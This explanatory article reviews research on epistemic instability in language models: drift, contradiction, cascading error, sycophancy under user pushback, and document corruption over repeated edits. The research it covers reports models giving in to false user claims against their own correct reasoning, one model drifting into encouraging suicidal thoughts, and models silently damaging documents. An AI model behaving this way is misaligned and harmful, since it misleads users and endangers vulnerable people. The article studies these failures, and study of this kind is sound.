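# Epistemic instability in language models: drift, contradiction and cascading error

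## How language models produce text, and three ways their claims become unstable

A language model is a computer system that writes text one piece at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece, given the text so far, and uses those probabilities to choose one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do AI agents, programs in which a model also searches the web, runs code or takes other actions. Epistemic instability is a model's failure to keep the same judgment on a question when nothing relevant to the judgment's truth has changed. A model can change its claims as a conversation goes on, make claims that cannot all be true, or build one claim after another on an early mistake. "Claim" and "judgment" here describe what the model writes, without assuming that it believes anything.

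The procedure that produces the text is simple enough to set out in full, and it explains a good deal of what goes wrong.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is usually a single token, while words in many other languages are split into smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. The context is the text available to the model when it chooses the next token. It can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and includes what the model has already written.

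A language model takes a context and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary, in which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the system picks "all", it adds the word to the context and runs the model again, and "the" now has the highest probability, 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the reply. Generating text one token at a time, with each choice based on all the tokens before it, is called autoregressive generation.

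The generation loop never deletes a token. A model can write that its last sum was wrong and continue from there, but the wrong sum stays in the context with the correction. Recent models have more room to correct themselves this way because they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. For a text of *n* tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$,

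$$P(w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

where the bar means "given". The first token has some probability, the second has a probability given the first, and so on to the end; the probability of the text is the product. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work a small case with data from an old restaurant-enquiry system in Berkeley, using a crude model in which each word depends only on the word before it. "I want English food" comes out at 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031, where the last factor is the chance that the sentence stops there. A modern model does the same multiplication with the entire context behind the bar instead of one word.

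The formula holds for any probability distribution over texts, so it doesn't by itself show that models must go wrong. It does show where instability can arise, because each token's probability depends on the context before it. Changing a word early in the context may change the probability of every later token, even if that word is irrelevant to the question.

The model supplies the probabilities, and a separate rule picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. The same model with the same context then gives the same text every time, but the text tends to be generic and repetitive, and Jurafsky and Martin note that large models do not use it in practice. The usual method is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance is its probability. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how far the draw favours the leading candidates. The network first gives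 each token *i* a raw score $u_i$, and the probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

In the four-word example the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and Jurafsky and Martin give these results:

| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
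| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At 0.1 the draw is nearly greedy, and at 10 it is close to a lottery with equal tickets.

A model can therefore give different answers to the same question either because the context changed or because it sampled a different answer from the same probabilities. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct sum and 0.1 to a wrong one in a given context, it will give the wrong sum in about one run in ten, even though its probabilities have not changed. Lowering the temperature reduces the variation caused by sampling, but not the variation caused by changes in context.

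Language models are statistical in the sense that training fits a probability distribution to a body of text, without anyone writing rules for what to say. The oldest method is to count which words follow which. Claude Shannon worked on predicting upcoming text in the late 1940s, and Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which coined the term "language model", developed word-count models for speech recognition between 1975 and 1985. In a toy corpus of three sentences ("I am Sam", "Sam I am", "I do not like green eggs and ham"), "am" follows "I" two times out of three, so its probability after "I" is 0.67. Counting fails for long contexts because most long strings of words have never occurred before, even on the whole web, so word-count models use only the last few words. Neural networks, and since 2017 the transformer design that nearly all large models now use, replaced the table of counts with a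 learned computation over the full context, which can give sensible probabilities to sentences that nobody has written. The aim of this initial training stayed the same, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as approximating the distribution of the training text. Further training then shifts the distribution towards replies that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, so a current chat model no longer simply reflects the text it was trained on, though it still writes by drawing tokens from a distribution.

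### What a chat model carries from turn to turn

Before each reply, a chat assistant's software combines the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's new message into one text, called the context. The model then generates a continuation of this text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. Anything it has learned from the conversation exists only in the context and, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, disappears when the conversation ends.

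Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so they must send the full conversation history with each request. An older Anthropic page, *Messages examples*, adds that the earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them. A model that receives such a history has no other record of the conversation to check it against.

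A chat model processes the whole conversation again at each turn and keeps no separate record of what it has asserted unless it is given one. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that transformers do not track commitments over time and can contradict themselves within a few tokens. The paper is conceptual and offers no experiment to support this claim. The claim also needs qualifying, because the transcript is a complete record of the conversation and trained networks do use it. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, describe components that link a later mention of a person back to an earlier one. But the design includes no list of which sentences are claims still in force. "Our limit is 2,000 dollars" appears in the context as ordinary text, just like the small talk around it, and its effect on the next token depends on what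 the network learned in training to do with such sentences. Developers can supply a separate record, for instance by having software save notes and insert them into later contexts, but the model receives those notes as more text.

### Drift, contradiction and cascading error

In an invented example, eight friends ask a model to plan a weekend trip with a limit of 2,000 dollars for the group. The model lists 640 dollars for train tickets, 720 for lodging and 510 for food, and gives the total as 1,770 instead of 1,870. It then says that 230 dollars remain and recommends a boat tour for 200. When one of the friends starts a new conversation and asks only for the sum of 640, 720 and 510, the model answers 1,870. Twenty turns later in the original conversation, after a long exchange about restaurants, the model suggests a more expensive dinner and describes the budget as "around 2,000 dollars",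 although nobody has changed the limit.

The boat tour is the result of a cascading error, a mistake that makes later mistakes more likely because later output builds on it. Only 130 dollars actually remain, so the tour brings the group's spending to 2,070 dollars. The steps after the wrong sum follow correctly from it, since 2,000 minus 1,770 is 230 and a 200-dollar tour fits into 230 dollars. Once the model has written 1,770, that figure is part of the context, and a sensible continuation of the text builds on the error.

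*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the idea a formula. Write $E_t$ for the event that the model's output at step *t* is wrong, and let *s* be the step of an early mistake. Then, for any later step *t*,

$$P(E_t \mid E_s) \geq P(E_t) + \Delta(t - s)$$

In words, the chance of an error at a later step, given an early one, is at least the ordinary chance plus an extra amount that depends on how far back the early error lies. The size of that extra amount is crucial and has to be measured. Even a large one would not prove a cascade, in which the earlier error causes the later one, because a hard task makes errors more likely both early and late. In the trip example, one could test for a cascade by changing 1,770 to 1,870 in the text, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether it still recommends the tour.

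*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* attributes the extra errors to training, because a mistake creates a context unlike the training text and the model has never trained on its own faulty output. This is true of the first stage of training. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the model always receives the correct preceding words in that stage, whatever it predicted. But the claim is too strong for current models as a whole, because their later training includes reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model writes complete answers and is rewarded for correct ones, so it does train on output that contains its own mistakes.

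The two sums, 1,770 and 1,870, contradict each other. A contradiction is two or more statements or judgments from one model that cannot all be correct. It does not show which statement is wrong, and both may be. A contradiction can also be indirect. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) observe in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that asserting one thing commits a speaker to others. A speaker who calls Paris the capital of France cannot coherently deny that Paris is in France. By the same reasoning, the model's answer of 1,870 conflicts with its recommendation of the tour, although the recommendation mentions no sum. The model may have added correctly in one conversation and not in the other because the contexts differed. The fresh conversation contained three numbers and a question, while the original contained a whole itinerary, and the probabilities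 for the next token need not be the same in both. An unlucky draw could also have caused the error, and a single pair of answers is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The softened limit is an example of drift, a change in a model's claims, conduct or reproduced content over repeated or extended use, without a good reason. The definition includes conduct because a model may start planning as if the limit were flexible without ever saying that it is. Reproduced content is text that a model copies or rewrites, such as a table of costs in which a figure has changed by the tenth revision. Drift occurs over a sequence of some length, while a contradiction can occur within one sentence.

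Cascading error counts as instability because one accidental mistake can change so much of what follows. A model that can correctly put the sum at 1,870 writes one wrong digit, then recommends things that the correct sum would rule out. The bad sum, the false remainder and the tour are all consistent with one another, because the model stuck to its earlier mistake. Drift is closer to the opposite, since the model gives too little weight to something correct from earlier in the conversation.

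Drift, contradiction and cascading error are categories of failure defined by what an observer can find in the transcripts. They do not correspond to three separate faults in the model, and all three occur in the trip example. Telling them apart still helps anyone repairing the plan, because correcting the sum would remove the reason for the tour but leave the softened limit unchanged.

### False answers and good reasons to change

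Many wrong answers are stable. If the model had written 1,770, stopped there, and given the same answer whenever anyone asked, it would have been wrong but stable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, whether or not its answers are stable. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers are hallucinations, and they also contradict each other. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten separate trials, though the correct answer is 1.

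Longer reasoning can also be stable but wrong. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) scores how unstable a model's reasoning is while the model writes it. A non-trivial share of the wrong runs score in the lowest fifth for instability, and the paper calls these "stable wrong". A check that looks only for instability will miss them.

A model can be right to change its answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that people often change their minds, typically when they learn something new, and then withdraw the old claim instead of holding both. When the two researchers compare a model's judgments across two tasks, they therefore require that neither prompt contain information the other lacks. If one of the eight friends writes that her aunt will add 300 dollars, the model should raise the limit from 2,000 to 2,300.

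A model can also have a good reason to change its answer without new information. If it rechecks its addition, finds 1,870 and withdraws the tour, the revision is justified. A user who only writes "are you sure?" has given it a reason to check its answer but not to change it. Real conversations are often less clear. If a user claims to be an accountant and insists on 1,770, that looks like evidence, and for a question harder than adding three numbers it might be. Anyone counting changed answers in an experiment must first decide how to classify such cases, and the results depend partly on that decision.

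### How researchers use the term

"Epistemic instability" has no settled meaning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use it narrowly to mean a failure to judge consistently. Their ProofGrid benchmark, a set of logic tests that a program can check, includes cases where a model writes a step in a proof but rejects the same step when asked about it alone. This is close to contradiction as defined above.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use the term differently, for a model's withdrawal of statements it had accepted when the semantic assumptions around them are altered. They tested 21 models. Unfamiliar, artificially generated statements generally led to more withdrawals than familiar fictional ones, and the rate of withdrawal often exceeded 50 per cent. A withdrawal may be correct if the altered assumption bears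 on the truth of the statement, but otherwise it is a failure.

Rosenbacke and colleagues (April 2026) use the term most broadly. They call a model unstable when it slips from retrieving something it has learned into speculation, or from sound reasoning into fragile extrapolation, without any sign of the change in its wording. They attribute this to the lack of an internal regulator. Such a slip may not alter any claim, and the guess may be correct, so no one could establish from a transcript alone that it happened. Detecting it would require signals such as disagreement between repeated samples or shifts in the network's internal activity, but Rosenbacke and colleagues describe these signals as hypotheses that still need validation.

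## Drift as a conversation grows longer

Each turn of a conversation adds text to the context, and even one added sentence can change a model's answer without giving any evidence on the question. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of its training) from five families of open models. In some runs they put the line "One of the listed options is B" before the question. The line gives no reason to choose B, because the list already shows that B is an option. It still made B more probable in every checkpoint, and its effect was at least half that of a line in which a professor of the subject endorses B.

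Whether such a nudge changes the answer depends on how far ahead the model's own answer was. Let $\hat{a}$ be the model's answer to the bare question and *x* the option named in the added sentence *s*. Yao and colleagues measure the lead, and the amount of it that the sentence takes away, as

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat{a}) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s)$$

where gap(*s*) is the lead that remains once the sentence is in the context. The model can switch to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose it gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and *x* 0.3. The lead is log 2, or about 0.7, and a push of 1 overturns it. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, the lead is about 3.9, and the same push leaves the answer as it was.

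### Belief shift after debate and reading

A long conversation contains thousands of such sentences. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured what whole debates and books do to a model's answers. They define a belief shift as a change in the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* once the model has accumulated a context *c*:

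$$p(y \mid x) \rightarrow p(y \mid x, c)$$

A parallel definition for behavior replaces *y* with an action *a*. A model might say it supports veganism, or it might pick a vegan restaurant when it has to book one. Both definitions also include changes made for good reasons, which are not drift.

Geng and colleagues tested deliberate persuasion and exposure separately. In the deliberate conditions, two models debated from opposite sides, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that tested safety rules. In the exposure conditions, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or researched the same subjects on the web, and nobody tried to persuade it. It answered 51 survey questions on matters such as gun control and abortion. Every model answered the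 same questions before and after. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column is for the technique of supplying facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
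| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

The models' actions changed along with their stated answers, but by different amounts and at different times. In debate, GPT-5 changed more of its answers than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed more of its actions than its answers. Over ten rounds of persuasion, the stated answers changed early and then settled, while the actions kept changing.

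These percentages probably overstate the effect of the context, because they count every answer that changed, including any that would have changed through random sampling alone. The political results suggest how large the overstatement could be. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to 21.6 per cent of the survey questions. That share rose by 7.2 points after conservative reading and fell by 1.4 points after progressive reading. Both shifts are well below the 13.5 per cent of answers that changed, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. Reading did move the models towards the politics of the text, but by less than the share of changed answers implies.

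Geng and colleagues also tested whether arguments about the survey topics caused the shift. They blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each topic and ran the reading condition again. With 200 sentences gone, Grok 4 still changed 90 per cent of its answers after conservative texts, as it had with the full text. (This test used only ten survey topics and a few texts.) They attribute the shift to the broader framing of the material. But the 200 sentences alone also changed 90 per cent of Grok 4's answers, which complicates that explanation because it shows that the on-topic passages could produce the shift by themselves. A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text has learned that a document tends to keep one outlook, so a conservative answer becomes more probable after a conservative book.

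### Fading instructions and character

A developer's instruction at the start of a conversation is also just part of the context, and everything that comes later can weaken its effect. Models do worse at tasks whose instructions arrive in pieces, but even an instruction that was complete from the start can have less effect as the conversation grows.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own standing instruction, such as to always reply in French or always be cheerful. At each round they swapped the latest message for a test question, and a short program scored the reply, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, followed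 its own instruction less and less over eight rounds and gradually took up the other copy's instruction.

Their explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1. If the instruction fills the first $|s|$ tokens, its share of the attention at token *t* is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

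where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token *i*. If the model spread its attention evenly, this share would shrink smoothly as the text grew. In LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that it stayed nearly constant within each reply and dropped sharply between turns, which points to the other speaker's text, rather than length alone, as the cause of the loss. They then built a method called split-softmax, which raises the weight on the instruction while the model writes, and it kept the model closer to its instruction. That result fits the hypothesis without proving it, because extra attention to an instruction might strengthen obedience whatever had caused the fading. Li and colleagues themselves present attention decay as a hypothesis, supported by the fact that the two declines occur together.

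More recent work looks at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the average activations of three open models as they played each of 275 characters, from lawyer to ghost. For each model, the researchers then subtracted the average across these roles from the average for its ordinary helpful manner. The result is a direction in the space of activations, called the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default character.

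Lu and colleagues then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed within their usual range in coding and writing help but moved well away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift of this kind therefore seems to depend less on the number of turns than on what the conversation has come to be about, although earlier turns help to determine what the user says next.

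The movement matters because models were more likely to give harmful answers when they were further from their default character. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a distressed user and ended by encouraging suicidal thoughts. To counter this, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which sets a floor under the position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

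Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* the axis and τ the floor. If the component of *h* along the axis falls below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. In two of the models, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. But the prompts in that experiment assigned the model a harmful character at the outset, so the figure measures resistance to role-play. The evidence that capping helps in long conversations comes from a few case studies, including the one with the distressed user.

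Drift may also settle down. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relates character drift to the idea that models talking without a human partner converge on whatever manner their training reinforced most. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tried to measure such a levelling off. They compared a model's probabilities for the next token, $q_t$, with those of a reference model, $p_t$, at each turn *t*:

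$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t)$$

Dongre and colleagues measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's output distribution and that of a reference, GPT-4.1 with the original goal in view. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. In one task, the model had to keep to a formal style while the user pressed for a chattier one. In another, it played a customer with a fixed aim. The divergence fluctuated around a level instead of climbing. They estimated that level by fitting $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, where $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$. If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low ones to rise, and the divergence settles at $-a/b$. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6.

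Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Random measurement noise also produces a negative *b*, because an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one. The first task lasted only eight turns, too few to rule out later growth. A stable level can also be bad, and 20.4 is far from a perfect match. The evidence that reminders help is stronger because it comes from a direct comparison of runs with and without them.

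### Reversals when a user objects

Most of the drift described so far happened without anyone telling the model it was wrong. When a user does object, the model may abandon a correct answer even if the user gives no reason. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early research. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged their answers with only "are you sure?", and the models changed 46 per cent of their answers.

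Repeated challenges test a model harder than a single one. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is certain of a false claim, never concedes, and answers each reply with a new one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns. A second model judged whether the tested model had collapsed, meaning it had stated the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of 100 factual questions on which each model had collapsed by a given turn. The last column gives the 25-turn figure for 100 questions that rest on a stereotype.

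| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 | 20 |

For each model, the factual figures include two to eight questions on which the first reply did not take the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and the judge, which could bias the results in its own row.

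A short test clearly misses many failures. In a longer test the total can only rise, because each conversation stops at the first collapse and every extra turn is another chance to fail. That alone could account for the rising totals, so they don't show that the models wear down. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the risk per turn fell. It still held its position on 75 questions after turn 5, then gave way on 20 of them (about 27 per cent) in the next five turns and on 8 of the remaining 55 (15 per cent) in the five after that, perhaps because the remaining questions were the ones it knew best. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of five models that handle images as well as text, found that Grok 4.2 Reasoning gave way less in its reasoning under repeated pressure (10.85 per cent) than under a single challenge (37.13 per cent).

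The content of the pressure also matters. Tang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50 per cent of the factual questions by turn 5 when the simulated user adapted to its replies, but on 20 per cent when the objections followed a fixed script. Replies weakened after 44 per cent of emotional appeals, compared with 26 per cent for all tactics together. Randomness in sampling explained little of the collapse, since the rate over 25 turns stayed between 91 and 93 per cent at four temperature settings.

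In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, but gave in at turn 12. Its written reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note. Among models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses examined, so simple forgetting is unlikely to explain those cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model chooses to please the user, but a reasoning trace can't establish a motive.

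An objection can both dispute the model's answer and propose another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured these effects separately in about 760,000 short replays with eleven recent models. Each replay had a control that was identical except for the missing objection, so that ordinary variation between runs could be subtracted. On moral questions, a user's fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of reversal by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, at 21.7 points against 13.1 for the opposing opinion. The models' ranking under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other. Both effects were nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's own repeated answers were split than on questions where they all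 agreed, as would be expected if the same pressure reverses an answer more easily when that answer has only a small lead over the alternatives.

That arithmetic no longer holds for some models once they have given an answer. When Yao and colleagues placed "I think the answer is X" before a question, with X a wrong option, models with conversational training chose X on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, they switched to X on 61 to 100 per cent. The trained versions of OLMo-2 gave up even the answers they had held most firmly. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception and kept about three quarters of its firmest answers.

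### Training on human approval

The usual explanation for why models abandon correct answers so easily is that they learn to seek approval. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often have people compare pairs of replies, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people prefer, and use its scores as a reward for the first. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, as recounted by Gupta and colleagues, found that both human raters and reward models can favour agreeable answers over correct ones.

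Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that preference changes the model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply *y* to a prompt *x* by a factor that grows with its reward *r*:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

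The number β sets how hard training pushes towards reward, and $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now sort the replies to a user's false claim into those that agree, with original probability $p^1$, and those that don't, with probability $p^0$. Let $m^1$ and $m^0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ in each group. The probability of agreeing then changes by

$$\frac{p^1 p^0 (m^1 - m^0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

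so it rises exactly when the agreeing replies have the larger average. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time, β is 1, and every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction. After training it agrees about 40 per cent of the time. If it had agreed only once in a thousand replies, the same reward would raise that to fewer than three in a thousand. Training on approval, in this account, amplifies a tendency that already exists, and it can also reduce one if the reward favours correction. In experiments Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common.

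Measurements at different stages of training show that the tendency has other sources too. The base models in the study by Yao and colleagues already deferred to claims in a prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept their answers when a user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training dropped more answers than its base model did. In the Tülu-3 family, this weakness was greatest after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations, and later training on preferences reduced it. In OLMo-2, it grew at each stage.

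Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development and found that both kinds of yielding appeared before the final training stages in most lines. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first training stage, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 0.24 more than a neutral remark did. This difference rose to 0.59 soon after the developers added training material containing instructions. Later training could raise or lower the average.

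The two studies differ on whether base models abandon an answer under a bare challenge, possibly because they tested different things. Yao and colleagues challenged correct factual answers that the model had produced itself, while Huang and Cai wrote a moral verdict into the transcript and challenged that. Neither result supports the view that training on approval creates sycophancy on its own.

### Telling a correction from giving way

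A count of changed answers can't distinguish a model that corrects itself from one that caves in. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and changes 20 answers after an objection. If all 20 changes went from right to wrong, it now has 60 correct answers, and if they all went from wrong to right, it has 100. The rate of change is 20 per cent either way. The remedy is to count the two directions separately, each against its own starting group:

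$$\text{giving way} = \frac{\text{right} \rightarrow \text{wrong}}{\text{right at first}}, \qquad \text{correction} = \frac{\text{wrong} \rightarrow \text{right}}{\text{wrong at first}}$$

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) pairs correct answers with pushback that contains no new information, and incorrect ones with relevant evidence.

Tran (2026) found in *Not One Belief* that bare objections such as "I think that's wrong" turned correct answers into wrong ones and corrected almost no wrong answers. Tran took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when asked once more. Further re-asking corrected two of them and a fresh conversation corrected none, but when the user supplied the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95 per cent of cases. Plausible wrong answers also drew the model away from correct ones, so a change from wrong to right may be mere copying.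 Experiments therefore need users who are wrong as well as users who are right.

Arithmetic tasks can help show why a model changes its answer. Huang and Zhang asked models to track two counters through many rounds and then challenged their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out numerical work in 15 per cent of its replies without pressure and in 70 to 91 per cent under most of the polite objections. When it did, it usually ended with the correct answer. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, with a gap of 65 percentage points under a mild challenge. When a user stated the opposite view and Claude Haiku 4.5 replied without showing any work, it reversed its answer 98 per cent of the time, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often the models reversed their answers would count both patterns as the same failure.

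Some tests count justified changes of view as errors. *FIGS* (2026) applied an existing measure of reversals to 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence and the model ought to have changed its view. The measure marked 25 of them as flips, but a judge that took the evidence into account passed 14 of those 25. Training a model to lower such a score would teach it to ignore evidence. A model that rarely changes its answers also gets a lower score without being more accurate. Yao and colleagues found that later training greatly increased the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives but improved its accuracy much less. A large lead makes a wrong answer harder to correct, just as it makes a right answer harder to overturn with a bad suggestion.

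## Drift when a model rewrites the same document many times

A document can drift even when each edit happens in a new chat, with no earlier messages and nobody arguing with the model. Suppose someone has a model edit the same report every week. The report can change in places that no instruction mentioned. Unlike a word processor, which changes only the line the user edits, a model that rewrites the file generates all of it again, token by token, and has to copy correctly every figure that should stay the same. If it miscopies one, the next session starts from the faulty version.

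The largest measurement of this kind of drift comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, simulates a user who asks a model to make one edit after another to a document without checking the results.

### Testing with round trips

Checking an edited document usually takes an expert who can write out the correct version. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one case the document is the accounts of a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, and the second is to merge the files back into one in order of date. A perfect editor would end up with the original accounts. If *s* is the original document, *M* the model, and $x^{\rightarrow}$ and $x^{\leftarrow}$ the two instructions, then

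$$t = M(s;\, x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t;\, x^{\leftarrow})$$

and the score is the similarity between *s* and $\hat{s}$, from 0 to 100 per cent.

Each instruction goes to the model in a fresh session with the current files and no history, so damage can pass from one step to the next only through the document. Laban told VentureBeat, in *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, that the models do not know whether a step is forward or backward. Even after several round trips, the score compares the document with the first original, so it reflects all the accumulated damage.

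Each domain has its own program for making the comparison. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not. Simpler measures were poor substitutes. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the similarity instead, and excluded cases that were obvious from length alone, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

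The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the edits don't require. Nineteen models each went through ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and started the list of edits again when it ran out. The table shows the average score of six of them, and the percentage of runs in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points.

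| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

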